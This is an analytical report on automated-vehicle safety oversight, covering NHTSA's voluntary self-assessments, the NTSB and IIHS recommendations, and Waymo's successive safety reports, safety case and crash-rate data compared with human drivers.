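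In January 2020 Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, compared NHTSA's policy with the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, which was grounded after crashes that killed hundreds of people. She argued that both regulators had grown too close to the industries they oversaw. James Owens, then NHTSA's acting head, defended the self-assessments as a "marketplace of ideas" in which developers would push one another to higher standards, according to Smart Cities Dive.

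Some evidence supports Owens's view. Koopman had noticed that later reports often covered subjects missing from earlier ones, and BMW's assessment fits that pattern. But the companies did not compete on results. The reports had no common format and gave no crash rates, so a customer could not tell which company's cars were safer, and a company therefore gained little by publishing an unflattering number.

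Chase (2022), in *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles*, went beyond disclosure and urged Congress to set binding federal safeguards, including performance standards. NHTSA (2020) had already warned, in an advance notice on a possible safety framework, that a premature standard might measure the wrong thing, give people a false sense of security and hold back better designs. That worry was reasonable with few vehicles in service. It does not apply to compulsory disclosure, because a company can report its crashes and the tests it uses before anyone has agreed on what counts as passing.

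### The NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the Uber crash in November 2019, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2019) identified Uber's inadequate safety culture and the need for risk management requirements for tests on public roads as safety issues. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory (recommendation H-19-47) and to set up a process for evaluating them continually (H-19-48). NHTSA was not required to accept these recommendations.

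The first recommendation would have required an assessment from Uber, which had published none when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. That alone might not have changed much, because Uber, despite its weak safety culture, could have stated that it had considered each element. The second recommendation was more important, because an evaluator could have asked how Uber made sure that its test drivers were watching the road. It would also have been more expensive, since NHTSA would have needed staff and criteria for the evaluations.

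Five years later, NHTSA had still not done what the NTSB asked. When NHTSA proposed in October 2024 to keep collecting assessments under the existing guidance, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy supported the extension but called it "insufficient" and repeated both recommendations.

### The request for crash and exposure data

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made a narrower request in response to the same proposal. Its researchers Eric Teoh and David Kidd welcomed the assessments but noted that NHTSA did not ask companies how they would support independent evaluations of their safety on real roads. They wanted each company to describe how and where it would publish its crash data and its exposure data, meaning how many miles its vehicles drove, where, and when. Exposure data are needed to turn a count of crashes into a rate, since ten crashes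 over 100,000 miles is a far worse record than ten over 100 million.

This demand was the easiest to meet because it required no new law or pass mark, only one more item in a voluntary document. A company that planned to publish nothing would have had to say so or visibly omit the item.

NHTSA gave the IIHS and the NTSB much the same answer in February 2025. It said that the guidance was voluntary, that the agency was only renewing its permission to collect the documents, and that revising the guidance was outside the scope of that procedure. It thanked the IIHS for a "valuable resource" and said it would stay in touch with the NTSB about the open recommendations. A paperwork renewal is not the place to rewrite policy, but NHTSA could have begun a separate revision of the guidance, which was by then more than seven years old.

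NHTSA defended the format, arguing that the assessments let companies explain their approach to the public without giving away trade secrets, and that each company could choose the layout that suited it. It said states could use the assessments to judge the safety implications of automated vehicles on their roads, decide on permits, and inform police and emergency crews.

Because developers could choose their own format, some assessments were less specific than others, which Williams illustrated with extracts on what a car does when something fails. One developer wrote that its car would switch on its hazard lights, sound the horn, hold the steering in its last position and brake at a constant rate to a stop. GM wrote that its car would slow down or pull over and stop, "as appropriate". Both passages met the guidance, but only the first gives an engineer or a police officer a clear idea of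 what to expect.

### Waymo's application in California

Waymo's April 2018 application to test 52 minivans in California with nobody at the wheel shows how a state could use an assessment. In the application, *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), Waymo relied on its 2017 safety report for the overview of how it designed, tested and validated its technology, and attached a copy.

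The state's form asked for a copy of a safety self-assessment only from companies that had already published one. Other items were compulsory. Waymo had to describe its intended ODD, explain how it would monitor the cars and their communication links, supply a plan for police encounters and outline the training of its remote staff. It also had to prove it had $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It attached a separate document on the area where the cars would drive, a detail missing from the public report.

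Waymo also had to certify that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions resembling each ODD and had reasonably determined that they were safe to operate there. This certification resembles the signed letter that NHTSA requested in 2016 and dropped a year later. The application supports NHTSA's claim that states find the assessments useful, but it also shows that California did not consider an assessment sufficient and used its own requirements to obtain the specific information.

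### Attempts to make the assessments compulsory

Congress came close to requiring safety assessments soon after Waymo published its report. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives had passed in September 2017, would have given the Department of Transportation two years to write a rule making them mandatory, and would have accepted voluntary ones until then. The Senate's AV START Act would have required an evaluation within 90 days of enactment, according to Laing.

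Both bills also offered the industry a large benefit. The House bill would have let each company sell up to 100,000 self-driving cars a year, and the Senate bill more than 80,000. A Senate committee approved the AV START Act in October 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019, so their requirement to publish an assessment never took effect.

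In its 2020 notice, NHTSA again raised the idea of mandatory reporting or disclosure, listing it among the options for a future safety framework and asking for comments. It has not required developers to publish self-assessments. In August 2026, NHTSA still described the assessments as voluntary in its index, under a paperwork approval that runs until April 30, 2028.

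## Waymo's later editions, crash data and safety case

Waymo continued to revise its self-assessment after 2017. The September 2020 edition kept the title, the five areas of safety and both appendices. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 15 billion in simulation. In October 2020, Waymo began publishing the kind of crash results that the first edition had left out.

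The new edition adds another hazard analysis method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Fault trees mostly trace accidents back to parts that break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, such as when a remote assistant and the car's software each depend on the other to detect a closed lane.

Waymo also described how it kept its test drivers alert, which it had not done in 2017. Drivers took a reaction test when they arrived at work. In the car, a monitoring system set off an alert if they closed their eyes or looked away from the road, and small tasks broke up the monotony. Experts at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute helped review the program. Waymo did not say how often the alerts went off, although Koopman had asked every company for figures on distraction.

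By early 2020, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix. Between 5% and 10% of them, or 50 to 200 a week, had no driver in the car. The driverless area covered about 50 square miles.

Parts of the 2020 edition are vaguer than the 2017 report. In 2017 Waymo wrote that its cars could drive in light to moderate rain, and that new software had to travel a set route "safely and consistently" on public roads before the whole fleet got it. Waymo dropped the first statement from the 2020 edition and replaced the second with a remark that it updates the fleet after gaining "greater confidence" in the software.

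Much of the other wording is unchanged, and Waymo sometimes left old figures in place when it added new ones. One page lists the Castle test site as 91 acres and says more than 20,000 scenarios have been produced there. Four pages later, the figures are 113 acres and more than 40,000 scenarios. The main text gives 20 million simulated miles a day, but a caption on the same page still gives 8 million.

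Waymo probably published other editions. *Waymo Safety Methodology* (2026), an individual's online compilation, lists one from 2018 and one from February 2021. It is not a strong source, because it gets the mileage in the 2017 report wrong. But VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* also says that Waymo had issued a report every year since 2017. NHTSA therefore probably missed several editions when it wrote in 2025 that it knew of no full updates.

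### How Waymo decides that a system is ready

On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public. Later that month, it published two safety papers explaining the decision and introduced them in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*.

The first paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), covers who decides that a car can drive without a human and on what grounds, which the 2017 report had left open. According to the paper, Waymo makes a new decision for each software upgrade, major hardware change or significant expansion of the ODD, and whenever it removes the test driver.

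Before a launch, Waymo sets performance criteria for the ODD as event rates, giving the most weight to the most severe events. Engineers then estimate how the system would perform in service. They can run the new software on recordings of past drives, or let it drive real roads with a test driver and simulate only what would have happened after each takeover. The second method is slower but more credible. They measure whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys traffic rules, and compare the predicted crash rates with those of human drivers.

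The final step is to judge whether the launch would create an "unreasonable" risk. Issues that need senior management go to the Waymo Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. After a launch, engineers on call around the clock can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

This is a real decision process, and Webb and colleagues rejected two easier tests. They considered an ordinary driving exam too low a bar, and wrote that a system can't be shown to be safe just because it never gets drunk or drowsy. The second point undercuts Waymo's use of the 94% figure in 2017. But the paper contains no numerical criteria, and Waymo kept its collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics proprietary. Outsiders therefore know that a threshold exists but not what it is, and the executives who apply it include people responsible for the product.

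### Every contact in 6.1 million miles

The second paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), gives results from the Phoenix area. It lists every contact between a Waymo car and another object, even a pedestrian walking into a parked or stopped car. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without drivers between January 2019 and September 2020. The paper also states the limits of the ODD much more clearly than the 2017 report. The ODD covered roads with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, by day and night, but excluded heavy rain and dust storms.

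The list has 47 events, of which 18 happened and 29 are simulated. Most of the simulated ones are collisions that a test driver prevented by taking over. To reconstruct them, Waymo's engineers worked in four steps:

1. They took the car's position and speed at the moment of the takeover and ran the same version of the software on the recorded sensor data, to see where the car would have gone.
2. They checked whether that path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
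3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded path with the output of a model of how people react to danger, which includes a response time and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the two still collided, they estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and the object hit.

The third step is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian who was not going to cross, but the test driver took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so the recording shows that car continuing at full speed through the place where the simulated Waymo would have been. If the Waymo had actually slowed, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

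More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. This result depends on the model of human reactions, which gives a single response to each situation. Real drivers vary, and some are looking at their phones. If the modeled driver brakes earlier than the real one would have, the simulation can miss a collision. Waymo has not released the models, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. In at least one case the assumption was cautious. A car was coming the wrong way late at night, and Schwall and colleagues assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react. In the simulation, the car hit the stopped Waymo at 29 miles an hour.

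The researchers did not expect life-threatening injuries from any of the 47 events, but eight, three actual and five simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. In nearly all 47, another road user broke a rule or made an error. The Waymo car was the one struck in 15 of the 16 rear-end events, including the only collision that occurred without a driver in the Waymo car. The Waymo cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object. On comparable American roads, 27% of fatal crashes involve one or the other.

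### From self-assessment to safety case

A VSSA covers a list of topics, while a safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which claims lack support. A company can truthfully list school buses in a VSSA as something it tests its cars on, but in a safety case it would have to claim that its cars stop for school buses, define how reliably they must do so, and supply the test results.

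Waymo set out its approach to building a safety case in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The safety case's main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the system's design, its driving behavior and its daily operation. It repeats the assessment for new cities, vehicles and major software changes, and separately checks whether the arguments are sound and the evidence is trustworthy.

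Waymo has mostly published the method behind its safety case. Its safety website says the case includes the results of validation tests, but the page does not contain the case or its acceptance criteria. Some results are public, including those from a study in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These pass rates come from Waymo's own simulator.

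TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case program in 2025. *Waymo Safety Methodology* reports that the auditors confirmed Waymo followed an industry best practice and an international standard for safety cases. They examined how Waymo builds its case but did not certify that its conclusions are correct.

### Federal crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, whoever was at fault. The reports cover many minor collisions that human drivers would never report to the police. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (December 2025), notes that the reports do not include the number of miles driven.

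Waymo's driverless fleet had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026, an increase of about 100 million in six months. At Waymo's average rate, those additional miles produce about 67 crashes with injuries. A reader who saw only the crash reports might conclude that the cars were becoming less safe, even though they were mainly driving more.

The counts have other weaknesses. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) noted that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several reports can describe the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they can learn about a crash. A company with better sensors and record-keeping might therefore report more crashes than a careless competitor. They concluded that the reports are useful for monitoring incidents but not for ranking companies by safety. The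 reporting rules also change, and Waymo (2025) had to adapt its data after NHTSA amended the order in June 2025.

Waymo has largely met the insurance institute's request for exposure data. Since late 2024 it has published its mileage by small map area, along with a list linking its crashes to the federal reports. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, knew of no other company that had done the same.

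### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo combines its crash and mileage data on a website called the Safety Impact Hub. The figures cover only rider-only miles, which are driven without a human driver in the vehicle to prevent a crash. Waymo had driven 271.3 million of these miles through June 2026, nearly 80 times the total in the 2017 report.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
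|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of roads Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

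The reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer than the benchmark, which implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the lower end. But Waymo lists a crash's serious-injury status as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, and reclassifying one or two cases would noticeably change the figure.

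Results for a single city can rest on too few crashes to show much. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes on average over that distance, with about a one in seven chance of having none.

In 2017 Waymo concentrated its track tests on four kinds of crash, and the breakdown by crash type can be used to check those priorities. Injury crashes are 96% lower than the human benchmark at intersections, 97% lower for single vehicles and 82% lower for sideways collisions, which include lane changes. Rear-end crashes are only 48% lower. If other drivers still cause most of these by running into the Waymo, as they did in the 2019 data, the software can prevent only some of them.

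The Phoenix figures also suggest how much the system has improved. The eight airbag-level events that Schwall and colleagues reported amount to about 1.3 per million miles, nearly the same as the hub's human benchmark of 1.32. By June 2026, Waymo's cumulative rate in Phoenix was 0.30 per million miles. The comparison is rough, since five of the eight events were simulated and the areas and years differ. Still, it suggests that without its test drivers, the 2019 system might not have been clearly better than people at avoiding such crashes.

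The benchmark is still not adjusted for time of day, because the mileage data do not allow it, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not prove that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Swiss Re, an insurance company working with Waymo, partly addressed this problem by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

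### Deaths, and who has checked the figures

Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which Scanlon and colleagues cite, its rider-only distance would correspond to about three deaths. Even zero deaths would be barely enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate was below the national one, and with even one death, the difference would not be statistically significant. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and rural roads.

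Waymo's researchers published crash-rate studies covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million rider-only miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Peer reviewers check methods and reasoning but do not normally audit a company's records. Understanding AI, an outside publication, reviewed the crash reports themselves in *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* (2025). It counted roughly 60 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment in more than 50 million miles and judged that human drivers would have had far more.

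Anyone can now download the data and recalculate the rates, but the mileage still comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the answer. Lin and colleagues described this as a tension between access and independence, since the operator has the best data and outsiders need enough of it to repeat the analysis. The evidence for fewer injuries is still strong, because comparisons using police-based benchmarks, insurance claims and airbag deployments all show large reductions.

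### School buses and other tests of the 2017 claims

In 2017 and again in 2020, Waymo listed detecting and responding to school buses among the skills it tested. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, according to *Waymo Safety Methodology*. Nobody was injured, but Waymo identified a software problem and filed a recall that December.

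The 2017 statement was true, since Waymo had said only that it tested the skill, but without a pass rate readers could not have known how reliable the skill was. Crash data would not have revealed the problem either, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not produce a crash report. Austin has one of Waymo's best crash records, with an injury crash rate 84% below the human benchmark.

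In an earlier investigation, opened in May 2024, NHTSA examined Waymo cars that broke traffic laws or crashed with no other vehicle involved. It began with 22 reports and identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes, before closing the case. Waymo had listed static obstacles and traffic laws among its tested skills in 2017, and its 2019 Phoenix data, which covered 6 million miles, contained no collision with a fixed object. A fleet that drives many times that distance can regularly have failures that were too rare to appear in the Phoenix data.

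In January 2026, a Waymo car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting a pedestrian in Santa Monica, California. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day. The car met the 2017 standard of "avoid or mitigate". A stricter test would be whether an attentive human driver could have stopped in time.
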